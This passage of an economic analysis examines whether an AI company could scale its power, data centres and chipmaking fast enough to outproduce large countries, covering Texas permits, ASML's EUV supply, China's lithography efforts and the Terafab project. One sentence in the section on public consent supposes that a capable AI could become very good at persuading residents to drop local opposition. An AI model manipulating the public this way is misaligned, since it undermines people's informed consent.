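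A permit does not guarantee that a power station will be built. Thomas counts 24 GW of permitted on-site gas plants for Texas data centres, but only about 3 GW is operating or under construction. Developers or customers have not yet decided to go ahead with the rest.

### Power for computers and power for industry

If all of SpaceX's 1.7 GW of computing capacity ran at full power for a year, it would use about 14.9 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity (1.7 GW × 8,760 hours). The table compares this with approximate average electricity demand in four places.

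| | Average demand | SpaceX's 1.7 GW in comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 480 GW | 0.4% |
| Texas grid | 55 GW | 3% |
| Netherlands | 13 GW | 13% |
| Estonia | 0.9 GW | 1.9 times |

The comparison is rough because data centres do not always run at full power. Cooling and other overheads would also add to the 1.7 GW if that figure covers only servers.

SpaceX's capacity nearly tripled in a year. At that pace, it would match average US electricity demand in about five and a half years, and the country would have to double its electricity supply to power it. Doubling the supply takes more than four years in Binder's model, even when the whole economy reinvests half its output.

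Even this much power would support only a small amount of heavy industry. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so SpaceX's 14.9 TWh would make about a million tonnes, a little over 1% of world output. The same electricity could instead make about 4 million tonnes of steel from ore, using hydrogen produced with electricity, or about 5% of US output. Making steel from scrap takes much less electricity, but an economy that doubles every year would soon run short of scrap.

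American industry uses about 115 GW of electricity on average, and it gets even more energy from burning fuel directly. Chemical plants also use oil and gas as raw materials. The robots would add to this demand. If each drew 500 watts on average, a million of them would need only 0.5 GW, but 100 million would need 50 GW, nearly as much as Texas uses now. A company could therefore have all the electricity its AI needed but only a small part of what it would need to outproduce a large country.

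### What better planning could shorten

Colossus 1 is the best evidence that intelligence can speed up construction. Human managers finished in four months a job that others had expected to take 24, which suggests that much of a normal schedule consists of caution, waiting and doing tasks one after another. An AI that planned as well as the best managers could shorten schedules at hundreds of sites at once, though few of those sites would have an existing building to start from, as Colossus 1 did.

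Better scheduling speeds up a project only if it shortens the step that finishes last. If a building takes 12 months, its permits nine and its turbines 36, halving the construction and permit times saves nothing, because the site still waits three years for power. The planner has to find another source of power, as developers already do. The second permit for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus would allow 620 gas engines of about 4 MW each, which come from different factories than large turbines do. Small engines generally burn more fuel for the same electricity, and their makers can also run out of capacity.

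AI could also make a data centre easier for the grid to supply. A batch of AI training is much easier to turn down at short notice than a steel furnace. Power companies build for the few hours of highest demand, so a data centre that moved its work to other hours would need fewer new lines and power stations. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* describes a Texas law that relies on a simple version of this shift. In an emergency, the grid operator will be able to tell large users with backup generators to draw less power.

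Better planning can do less to speed up physical processes. Concrete is a minor problem, because fast-setting mixes gain enough strength in days and steel frames can replace some of it. Turbine blades are a bigger problem. They work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so foundries grow many of them as single crystals by drawing the mould slowly out of a furnace. Each casting takes only hours, but just a few foundries can do it well. AI might quickly reduce the number of faulty blades, but a large increase in output would require new foundries and trained staff. The company would have to wait for its suppliers to add these before it could build its own factory.

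AI could write a permit application in a day and answer an official's questions at once, but it could not shorten the public comment period set by law. If every developer could apply this easily, the queue would also grow. Texas already has this problem with grid connections. Its grid operator has requests for 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand of 91 GW, and the state's chief utility regulator expects much of that never to appear. Regulators can respond by requiring developers to put up money. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a gigawatt, to enter the first group.

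Public consent may be the hardest part to speed up. The Business Journal (2026) reports that New York's governor paused construction of the largest data centres for a year, and that San Marcos became the first Texas city to declare a moratorium. In Hill County, Texas, a moratorium lasted only a month before a developer sued for $100 million and the county withdrew it. A capable AI could choose sites with fewer neighbours and design quieter plants that use less water. It might also become very good at persuading residents, which would make local opposition less of an obstacle.

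### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) states that no project could move forward until the audit was complete. The same day, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, stopped its study of the first group of about 300 large projects (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay almost 50 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

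National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) pointed out that the order might not cover projects that generated all their own power, or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. Seven weeks later, on 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centre projects, which also blocked new on-site gas plants. Some construction permits still got through. When campaigners noticed, the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

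The audit also gave the state information it had failed to get from earlier surveys about water use, which developers had ignored. ERCOT's new survey had more than 250 questions, including some about ownership and subsidies, and projects that refused to comply could lose their place in the queue. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had responded by early December, though only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public.

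Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on local impacts, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The permit freeze had lasted eight weeks and ended before the audit, which ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December. The first group of grid projects could not move forward until mid-December.

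Thomas found that the agency approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants, including SpaceX's, within days of restarting. He expects it to approve another 6 to 10 GW before the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January. She has promised a longer pause, until legislators pass stricter laws, so developers have a strong reason to get their permits before her term begins.

The pause shows that a government can stop new grid connections within a day, without knowing what a company's AI can do, because the projects all need approval from the same body. Keeping the pause in place was harder. The pause also applied to every company's new projects but not to data centres that were already running, so a company that already had enough computers and generators would have lost none of its lead.

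## What it takes to make advanced chips

A company with data centres full of chips could keep running its AI for several years without buying more, but it would need new chips to expand. The most advanced chips are made in fabs that cost tens of billions of dollars and use machines that very few companies know how to build.

### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 millimetres across. The fab builds circuits on the wafer one layer at a time. ASML's *Strategic report* lists the steps for a single layer. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with *photoresist*, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of a master pattern, called a mask, onto the photoresist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the material that the photoresist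 doesn't protect. A beam of ions may then change the electrical properties of the silicon. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist and starts the next layer. Going from bare wafer to finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months.

Lithography determines how small the circuits can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is

CD = k₁λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Suppose k₁ is 0.3. The best machines that use *deep ultraviolet* (DUV) light have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which they reach by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They can print features of about 43 nanometres in one exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of 0.33 the limit falls to about 12 nanometres.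 ASML's newest "High-NA" machines, at 0.55, reach about 7. (Names such as "2-nanometre" are labels for generations of technology and don't measure any part of the chip.)

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 tiny drops of molten tin a second. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam travels through a near-vacuum and bounces off mirrors instead of passing through lenses.

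After the last layer, the fab tests the chips, and packaging plants cut up the wafer and mount the working chips. An AI processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips with thousands of vertical connections running through them. The packaging plant puts several stacks right next to the processor so that data can move between them quickly. A shortage of either HBM or packaging capacity therefore leaves a chipmaker with working processors that it can't sell.

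### How small errors add up

Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. About 37% of chips (0.999^1,000) survive all the steps. With a success rate of 99.99% per step, about 90% survive, and with 99%, almost none do.

This is a simplification, because some steps are far riskier than others, defects tend to cluster, and a fab can strip and repeat a bad lithography step before etching makes it permanent. Engineers often use a different formula, yield = e^(−AD), where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.1, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 90%, but an AI processor of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45%. Designers recover some of the loss by including spare circuits, so a chip with a few faults can still be sold as a slightly slower model.

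Either way, a new fab that is nearly as good as TSMC's at every step could still throw away most of what it makes.

### Suppliers with few or no rivals

| Input | Who supplies it |
| --- | --- |
| EUV machines | ASML only |
| Optics for those machines | Carl Zeiss SMT only |
| Machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec, in Japan |
| Photoresist | Mostly a few Japanese companies |
| Chip design software | Mostly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
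| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| The most advanced processors | Mostly TSMC, then Samsung and Intel |

According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, SK Hynix and Samsung control about 85% of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market and Micron has the rest. The supply of materials can be just as concentrated. Mines around one town in North Carolina, Spruce Pine, produce most of the high-purity quartz used in the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon. A hurricane stopped those mines in 2024, but they soon reopened and manufacturers had quartz in stock, so no chip shortage followed. A permanent cut-off would be harder to manage. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Reuters report that TSMC has begun looking for equipment with fewer rare-earth parts because it worries about Chinese export restrictions.

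ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and many parts of its EUV machines each have only one source. ASML tells investors that Zeiss's capacity limits how many lithography machines it can make, and that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying optics for long. Part of the bottleneck that people usually attribute to ASML is therefore in the few German workshops where Zeiss makes the mirrors.

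ASML's *Financial performance* reports sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four High-NA models, up from 44 in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* gives a 2026 target of about 65 standard EUV machines. In the third quarter, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million ($270 million) each. At that price, the money Anthropic expects to raise by selling shares would pay for almost six years of output at the 2026 rate.

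But ASML doesn't have six years of output available to sell, because it is already taking orders for delivery in 2028 and some customers want to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. It plans to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and may do so again in 2028, which would bring it to about 110 standard machines a year. Output growing 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about one year for Binder's automated economy.

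A company that wanted only one fab would need a modest share of ASML's EUV machines. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Samsung ordered roughly 20 for a single very large fab, which is nearly a third of ASML's 2026 target, but a smaller fab could use fewer. The company's problem would be getting a place in the queue and finding ASML willing to sell, a point that Davidson and Kokotajlo disputed. ASML's total output would limit a company that wanted to double its chip supply every year.

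Most chips don't need EUV. Rhodium Group estimates that older types make up nearly 90% of chips sold, by number, and that one humanoid robot might contain about 1,000 of them, for jobs such as controlling motors and managing power. These older types are much easier to make, but China had 40% of their global production in 2025, which adds to its hold on robot parts.

### How long new fabs take

Four recent projects outside the industry's main centres give a rough idea of how long a newcomer would need. The dates and original costs come from the companies' announcements.

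| | Announced | Construction began | First volume production | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSMC, Arizona (first fab) | May 2020 | April 2021 | Late 2024 | $12 billion at first; the site has since grown to many fabs |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | 2022 | Planned for 2024, then put back to 2026 or later | $17 billion at first, later more than $37 billion for a larger plan |
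| Intel, Ohio (first fab) | January 2022 | 2022 | Planned for 2025, then put back to 2030 or 2031 | $20 billion at first, later about $28 billion, for two fabs |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | February 2023 | September 2023 | Planned for 2027 | About ¥5 trillion (over $30 billion) |

TSMC took three and a half years from the start of construction, and Rapidus plans to take about four. Samsung's and Intel's timelines are poor guides to what is physically possible, because both companies slowed down when they lacked customers or money. A company that wanted the chips for itself would have no such reason to wait.

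TSMC's spending has grown greatly since 2020, and James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, puts its total US commitment at $265 billion. Yet its newest proposal is no quicker than its first. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes a plan to start building in 2027, open in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. TSMC hasn't committed to the site, and the schedule partly reflects when it expects to need the capacity, so it could probably build faster if it had to. Tom's Hardware estimates that a plant able to start 20,000 of the most advanced wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. Tools and equipment account for 62% of the spending in the Texas plan.

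Constructing a fab's building takes less time than equipping it and starting volume production. TSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of the first tools at its first Arizona fab in December 2022, 20 months after construction began, and volume production took another two years. TSMC expects to be faster at its second Arizona fab, where Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expected tools to start moving in during the last quarter of 2026. By mid-October they were arriving, and 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期* reports that volume production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule. If so, TSMC will have cut the time from tool arrival to volume production from two years to one or less.

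TSMC can make advanced chips in Arizona because it is copying a process that already works in Taiwan and can bring experienced people from there. According to reports in 2024, early yields at its first Arizona fab were slightly higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

Developing a new process is much harder. Samsung announced 3-nanometre production in June 2022, in a finished South Korean fab with all the equipment it wanted, but press reports three years later still put the yield at about half. Rapidus, which is working from technology developed with IBM, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in July 2025 and doesn't plan volume production until 2027. An AI company with no process to copy would be in a similar position to Rapidus, or a worse one if it couldn't license the technology.

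### China without EUV

China's chip industry has a lot of money, many engineers and a strong motive, but it has to do without the key supplier, ASML, which has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales in 2018, according to Jacobs in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

The foundry SMIC and the technology company Huawei have got surprisingly far with DUV. They print the finest layers in several passes. Each pass adds steps and has to line up with the others. In the simple model above, 200 extra steps at 99.9% reliability would reduce the surviving share from 37% to 30%. The method also uses more machine capacity for each wafer.

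SMIC made the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced Chinese chip when Huawei launched it in a phone in late 2025. SemiAnalysis judged that it performed like the chip in a three-year-old flagship Android phone, according to Kwang and Lee's *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* In October 2026 Huawei released a successor that uses "Logic Folding", which arranges circuits so that signals travel shorter distances. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Huawei hopes this approach will match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. That is a company's target, but clever design can make up for some of what a chipmaker loses by using a worse lithography machine.

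Quantity is a bigger problem for China than quality. Rhodium Group estimates that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7-nanometre is over 11 times SMIC and Huawei's 7-nanometre capacity. In its worst case for yields, with a quarter of that 7-nanometre capacity going to Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China could make enough processor dies for about 1.2 million of them in 2027. With 50% yields and half of the capacity, it could make enough for over 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and has been expanding since.

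Even then, China might not have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the processors. The United States has banned HBM sales to China, and stocks of foreign HBM are limited. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was aiming to mass-produce an older generation of HBM in 2026, but Rhodium Group considers its ability to deliver unproven.

SMIC and CXMT also rely on foreign companies to keep their existing machines working. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to stop servicing and supplying parts for controlled equipment in Chinese fabs. Without that support, the machines would get worse and eventually fail. An AI company that owned a fab would have the same weakness, because its government could order toolmakers to stop servicing its machines without having to seize the fab.

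China's attempt to make its own EUV machines has gone faster than some people expected but is far from finished. Jacobs cites a Reuters report on a prototype in Shenzhen that fills nearly a whole factory floor. Former ASML engineers helped build it, using parts from older, second-hand ASML machines. The team finished it in early 2025, the same year ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years". The prototype produced EUV light but hadn't made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

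In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up, Landau Flint, exhibited a separate EUV light source in Shanghai. According to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), one of the company's sources produces just over 15 watts and can run for more than 100 hours, whereas commercial machines need hundreds of watts and must run reliably for long periods. Staff at the exhibition thought series production was three to five years away. A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date.

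The optics may take China longest to develop. Zeiss needs months to make and align a set of mirrors, and the Chinese institute working on replacements still trails it in accuracy and consistency. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that China could demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to have one fit for high-volume production within a decade. He noted that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never got EUV to work.

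Expert forecasts in this area deserve some suspicion, though, given what happened with DUV. bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* mentions a June analysis by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, which predicted that Chinese immersion DUV machines would not be used commercially until the mid-2030s. It also cites a report in The Information that a state-owned company in Shanghai has begun mass-producing them, with five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027. ASML makes about 130 immersion machines a year. The Chinese machines still use some critical Japanese parts, are less productive than ASML's, and may need many months of testing before a fab can rely on them.

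If the 2030 date is right, China will have needed about a decade to get working chips from a machine it could partly copy. This seriously weakens the idea that an AI company could build its own substitute if ASML refused to sell to it. But China didn't have superhuman software, and we can't tell from its experience how much of the decade was spent thinking and how much was spent making and testing parts.

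### What better software could speed up

Chip design is the most obvious place for AI to help, because it is almost entirely cognitive labour. The measured gains are real but easy to overstate. In 2021 Google researchers reported in Nature that their AI could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. A 2023 study by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found that older optimization methods and commercial software often did better. Google objected that the researchers hadn't trained the system in the same way, and the dispute hasn't been fully settled.

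Gains in simulation have been larger. Before making a mask, engineers calculate how to distort its pattern so that the right shape ends up on the wafer. Nvidia and TSMC reported in 2024 that running these calculations on Nvidia's chips made them 45 to 60 times as fast. Most of the speedup came from the hardware and rewritten code, and AI added perhaps another factor of two.

The best experiment I know of for testing who is good at what inside the fab would be hard to improve on.

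In a study published in Nature in 2023, Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research had engineers and algorithms compete to develop a working recipe for one etching step at the lowest cost. Engineers did better at the start, when almost nothing worked, and algorithms did better at the fine adjustments near the end. Having an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with using the expert alone. The etching was simulated on a computer, and it is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip.

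ASML uses AI to diagnose faults in its machines, plan production and shorten development, but its annual report gives no figures for the gains. Using AI to control chipmaking tools looks promising because the tolerances are so tight. ASML says a change of a thousandth of a degree can matter in some operations, and software can detect and correct such changes far more often than a person could.

The quickest way to get more chips may be to improve existing fabs. ASML's next EUV model will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and the company also sells upgrades for older machines. If better software raised the output of the roughly 300 EUV machines already installed by the same 13%, that would be like adding about 40 new ones. TSMC is similarly converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. But these gains go first to whoever owns the fab, so an AI company would have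 to bargain with TSMC for a share.

Smarter software has much less effect on how long a wafer takes to make. Suppose a new fab starts with 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre and is making an AI processor of eight square centimetres. Its yield is about 2%. Each batch spends three months in the fab, and engineers use the results to remove a third of the defects. After four rounds, or a year, the yield reaches 45%. If AI let them remove two-thirds each time, the yield would reach 64% after two rounds, but those rounds would still take six months. Real fabs improve somewhat faster because they run batches in parallel and test short sequences of steps separately.

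AI would also need to know what experienced engineers know, and much of that isn't written down. ASML says people with the right expertise are scarce and usually can't be hired from other industries, and that training takes longer as its machines become more complex. An AI with access to a fab's sensors could probably learn a lot of this from the data. A company without a fab wouldn't have that data, which is the same handicap it would face with robots.

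Based on these figures, a company that can buy everything it needs and copy a working process might, in the best case, take roughly 27 months, compared with the 42 that TSMC needed in Arizona. It might wait 15 months for EUV machines while it constructs the building. Installing the equipment might then take six months with excellent planning, and running two rounds of wafers might take another six. This estimate assumes that ASML gives the company a place in its queue and that no government objects.

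## Attempts by AI companies to make their own chips

Few of the largest buyers of AI chips have tried to make them. A buyer can depend less on chipmakers by designing its own chips, reserving capacity at a foundry, financing a fab that another company runs, or running its own fab.

Designing its own chips frees a company from buying Nvidia's, and Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after direct costs. The design work is mostly cognitive labour, which suits software companies, but a foundry still has to make the chips. Tesla has designed a processor called AI5 for its cars and robots, but its design partner has only a limited share of TSMC's capacity. *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026) cites Taiwanese press reports that the partner is giving that capacity to more profitable orders from Microsoft and Google. This may delay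 mass production of AI5, which is planned for 2027.

Companies that design their own chips can reserve manufacturing capacity in advance to try to secure their supply. In 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, to make Tesla's next chip until 2033. The contract reserves capacity for Tesla, but Tesla still depends on Samsung to get the fab working and run it.

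A customer that finances a fab has more influence over what the fab makes. Sony, Denso and Toyota own minority stakes in a fab that TSMC runs in Kumamoto, Japan. It uses older processes and reached volume production about 32 months after construction began. A company that runs a fab itself controls the output, but has to find the process, the machines and the staff.

### Where the AI companies stand

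| Company | Its own chips | Who makes the chips it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015; seventh generation on general release in November 2025 | TSMC, with Broadcom as a design partner |
| Amazon | Trainium; third generation released in December 2025 | TSMC |
| Microsoft | Maia 200, announced in January 2026 | TSMC |
| Meta | MTIA, first shown in 2023 | TSMC |
| OpenAI | A chip developed with Broadcom, announced in October 2025 | TSMC, according to press reports |
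| Anthropic | None announced by the end of 2025 | TSMC, through Google, Amazon and Nvidia |

Five of the six companies design their own chips, and all five rely on TSMC to make them. Their programmes weaken Nvidia's position but strengthen TSMC's, because TSMC can choose between customers.

OpenAI has also tried to reserve memory supplies. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, but these are much weaker than contracts. In 2025 Anthropic ordered $21 billion of equipment from Broadcom, built around Google's chips, which gave it more computing power but no control over how the chips are made.

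### Altman's plan for new fabs

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to investors about raising $5 trillion to $7 trillion for chip production and related power supply. The sum was roughly ten times the world's annual chip sales. Under the plan, existing chipmakers would have run the new fabs, and OpenAI would have promised to be a major customer. Altman later denied saying he was raising $7 trillion.

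When Altman spoke to TSMC's executives about 36 new fabs, they thought the idea absurd, the New York Times reported that September. In October, Reuters reported that OpenAI had put the fabs on hold because they would cost too much and take too long, and that it would focus on designing a chip.

TSMC had good reason to be cautious, because a fab has to stay busy for many years to repay its cost and OpenAI had less than $4 billion of revenue in 2024. Now that revenues are more than ten times as large, an AI company could more credibly promise to keep a fab busy. It would still need an experienced chipmaker to agree to run the fab, unless it was willing to do so itself.

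### What Terafab is meant to be

Terafab is a project by Tesla and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to make their own chips. Elon Musk announced it in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. None of these companies has run a fab before. Tesla is building a research fab beside its Austin car factory, and SpaceX is responsible for a much larger production fab in Grimes County, north-west of Houston. According to DonanımHaber's *Intel’in 14A çip teknolojisine ilk büyük müşteri*, the research fab would cost about $3 billion and produce a few thousand wafers a month.

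Intel joined Terafab in April, and Musk said the project would use 14A, the next-generation manufacturing process Intel is developing. Most observers expect Intel to license 14A to Terafab, but neither side has published terms.

| When (2026) | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | $20 billion to $25 billion | Tesla's first estimate |
| May | $55 billion, or up to $119 billion with later phases | SpaceX's plans for Grimes County |
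| June | $5 billion by the end of 2030 | Minimum in the signed county agreement |
| August | $16.8 billion | Announced first phase |

Tesla's finance chief gave the first estimate, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026). The May figures in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) came from a public notice.

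The commitments are much smaller. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter's study of the filings, $4.5 billion would satisfy the county, and SpaceX can leave at 30 days' notice (capefearadvisors, 2026). In July, with nothing yet built to tax, leaving would have cost it about $10 million. SpaceX told investors when it sold shares to the public that it had only a "general framework" with Tesla and that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project" (Electrek, 2026). When an analyst asked about Terafab's capital needs in August, SpaceX's finance chief answered without giving a figure (SpaceX, 2026).

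Musk wants Terafab to produce enough computing hardware each year to use a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the world's AI data centres have a total capacity of about 44 gigawatts. One year's output from Terafab would need about 23 times that, or twice the average electricity demand of the United States. Musk plans to put 80% of the hardware into orbit, where solar panels would power it.

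The production plans fall short of the terawatt target. Nikkei reported that Terafab has told suppliers it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, with 700,000 for memory and 300,000 for processors. If each processor wafer yields 60 large chips and each chip draws a kilowatt, a year's output would draw about 216 gigawatts, roughly a fifth of the target.

Even that would cost far more than $119 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that capacity for 20,000 advanced wafers a month costs $25 billion to $35 billion. At that rate, the processor lines alone would cost $375 billion to $525 billion. Bernstein analysts estimate that the full terawatt would cost $5 trillion to $13 trillion.

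Musk also says the finished plant's output would be worth more than the GDP of all but about 20 countries, which would mean over $1.1 trillion a year. This is the closest any AI company has come to claiming that it will outproduce states. However, sales include the value of materials and parts bought from others, which GDP leaves out. Chip prices would also fall if one plant increased the supply many times over.

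### Tools, people and power

SpaceX reportedly ordered chipmaking equipment in April 2026, months before it announced the Terafab site. ASML's finance chief said in July that ASML had taken Terafab into account in its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML уже подстраивает свои мощности под Terafab* (2026). The first EUV machine should arrive in 2027, though reports differ on the month.

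In December The Information reported that Terafab might want up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, at a cost of about $40 billion. If ASML raised its output to about 110 standard machines a year by 2028 and held it there, 100 machines would be about a quarter of its total output from 2027 to 2030. ASML's forecasts include almost none of this possible demand, according to TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML*. Musk has thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries, so ASML is clearly willing to sell to a newcomer, but this doesn't show that Terafab has ordered 100 machines.

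The first leader named for Terafab is Gary Jiang, whom Tesla hired in June. He spent 17 years at Intel, where he managed the installation and start-up of equipment for its 18A process. SpaceX's subsidiary commits to creating 80 jobs in its applications for school-tax relief, while SpaceX commits to 1,800 in the county agreement and the governor announced 3,000 for the first phase. TSMC sent hundreds of American recruits to Taiwan for long training before its first Arizona fab opened. Terafab would need similar help from Intel to train its workers, but it is unclear whether Intel has agreed to provide any.

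The county agreement describes gas-fired power stations on the site, separate from the public grid. Generating power on site avoids the Texas queue for grid connections, but SpaceX will need turbines or engines and an air permit.

It is also unclear exactly when construction of the production fab began. Drone footage from September showed workers digging foundations. Origo cites Dodge Construction Network data that rank the first phase as the largest non-residential building project started in the United States in October. Yet KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives 1 December as the start of the official construction window, with county officials still reviewing permits. Groundwork was probably at an early stage in December.

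### Two timetables

| Milestone | Musk's target | SemiAnalysis's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research fab in Austin | First test chip around the second quarter of 2027 | Ready to process wafers around January 2028 |
| Grimes County fab | Volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028 | Volume production by mid-2030 |

Musk gave his dates in October and said they had "big error bars". *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives forecasts from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which allows 20 months to build the Grimes County fab, 17 to equip it and six to reach volume production. The total of 43 months is almost exactly what TSMC needed for its first Arizona fab. Musk's target allows about two years from October 2026, less than the 27 months that even a company with superhuman AI might need.

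SpaceX's tax filings, made before the August announcement, fit the slower timetable better. According to capefearadvisors, the company expected taxable property on the site to be worth $40 million in 2026, $176 million in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. Taxable value understates spending, but the 2028 figure is a small fraction of what an advanced production line costs. SpaceX would have to spend much faster to meet Musk's target.

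Intel's 14A process is another reason to doubt that Terafab will start production in 2028. Intel plans to begin volume production on 14A in the second half of 2028, if all goes well. To meet Musk's target, Terafab, a newcomer, would have to copy the process while Intel was still learning to use it. On SemiAnalysis's timetable, Terafab would start at least a year and a half after Intel and could copy a process that already worked.

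If Terafab is late, the fallback is for Intel to make Tesla's chips in its own fabs. In October Musk also confirmed talks with TSMC, and rumours spread that TSMC would take over Terafab. Musk replied that his companies would build and run it themselves but that TSMC could sublease part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* explains that a sublease would be difficult because TSMC would need different equipment for its own process and Intel would want to keep its secrets from a competitor in the same building.

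By early December 2026 Terafab had made no chips, so its yield could not yet be compared with other chipmakers'. SpaceX has chosen to use only Nvidia hardware in its data centres and plans to have a cluster of 440,000 new Nvidia processors running by mid-2027.

### More control, but the same suppliers

A working fab would solve a supply problem for Musk's companies. SpaceX warned investors that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026). With its own fab, SpaceX could decide which chips to make first and couldn't lose its place in a supplier's queue to Microsoft or Google.

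But Terafab would still need ASML's machines, and it plans to buy other equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, which also supply other advanced fabs. SpaceX would also depend on Intel, unlike TSMC's customers. Intel could withhold improvements to the manufacturing process, and toolmakers could stop servicing their machines, so a fab would be a weak asset for a company in conflict with its government.

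Terafab also relies on tax relief. Grimes County has agreed to take $20 million a year in place of normal property taxes, Texas has promised a $30 million grant, and SpaceX's subsidiary has applied for school-tax relief worth about $1.66 billion through 2046. The subsidiary wrote in its applications that without the school-tax relief it would probably move the project to a place such as Arizona (Hong 2026, *Everything's bigger in Texas*).

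Such tax relief is common in the industry. Bach reports in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site* that Texas Instruments received a 90% cut in local property taxes for ten years on each of its new fabs in Sherman, Texas. The school-tax relief is only 1.4% of $119 billion, so a determined company could do without it. SpaceX's threat to leave shows that a company has bargaining power while states are competing for its fab. It loses much of that power once it has put billions of dollars of machinery in one place.

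Political support can change too. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic nominee for governor, accused Greg Abbott's office of favouring Musk's companies and asked for its correspondence with them, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026).

### How far an AI company could get

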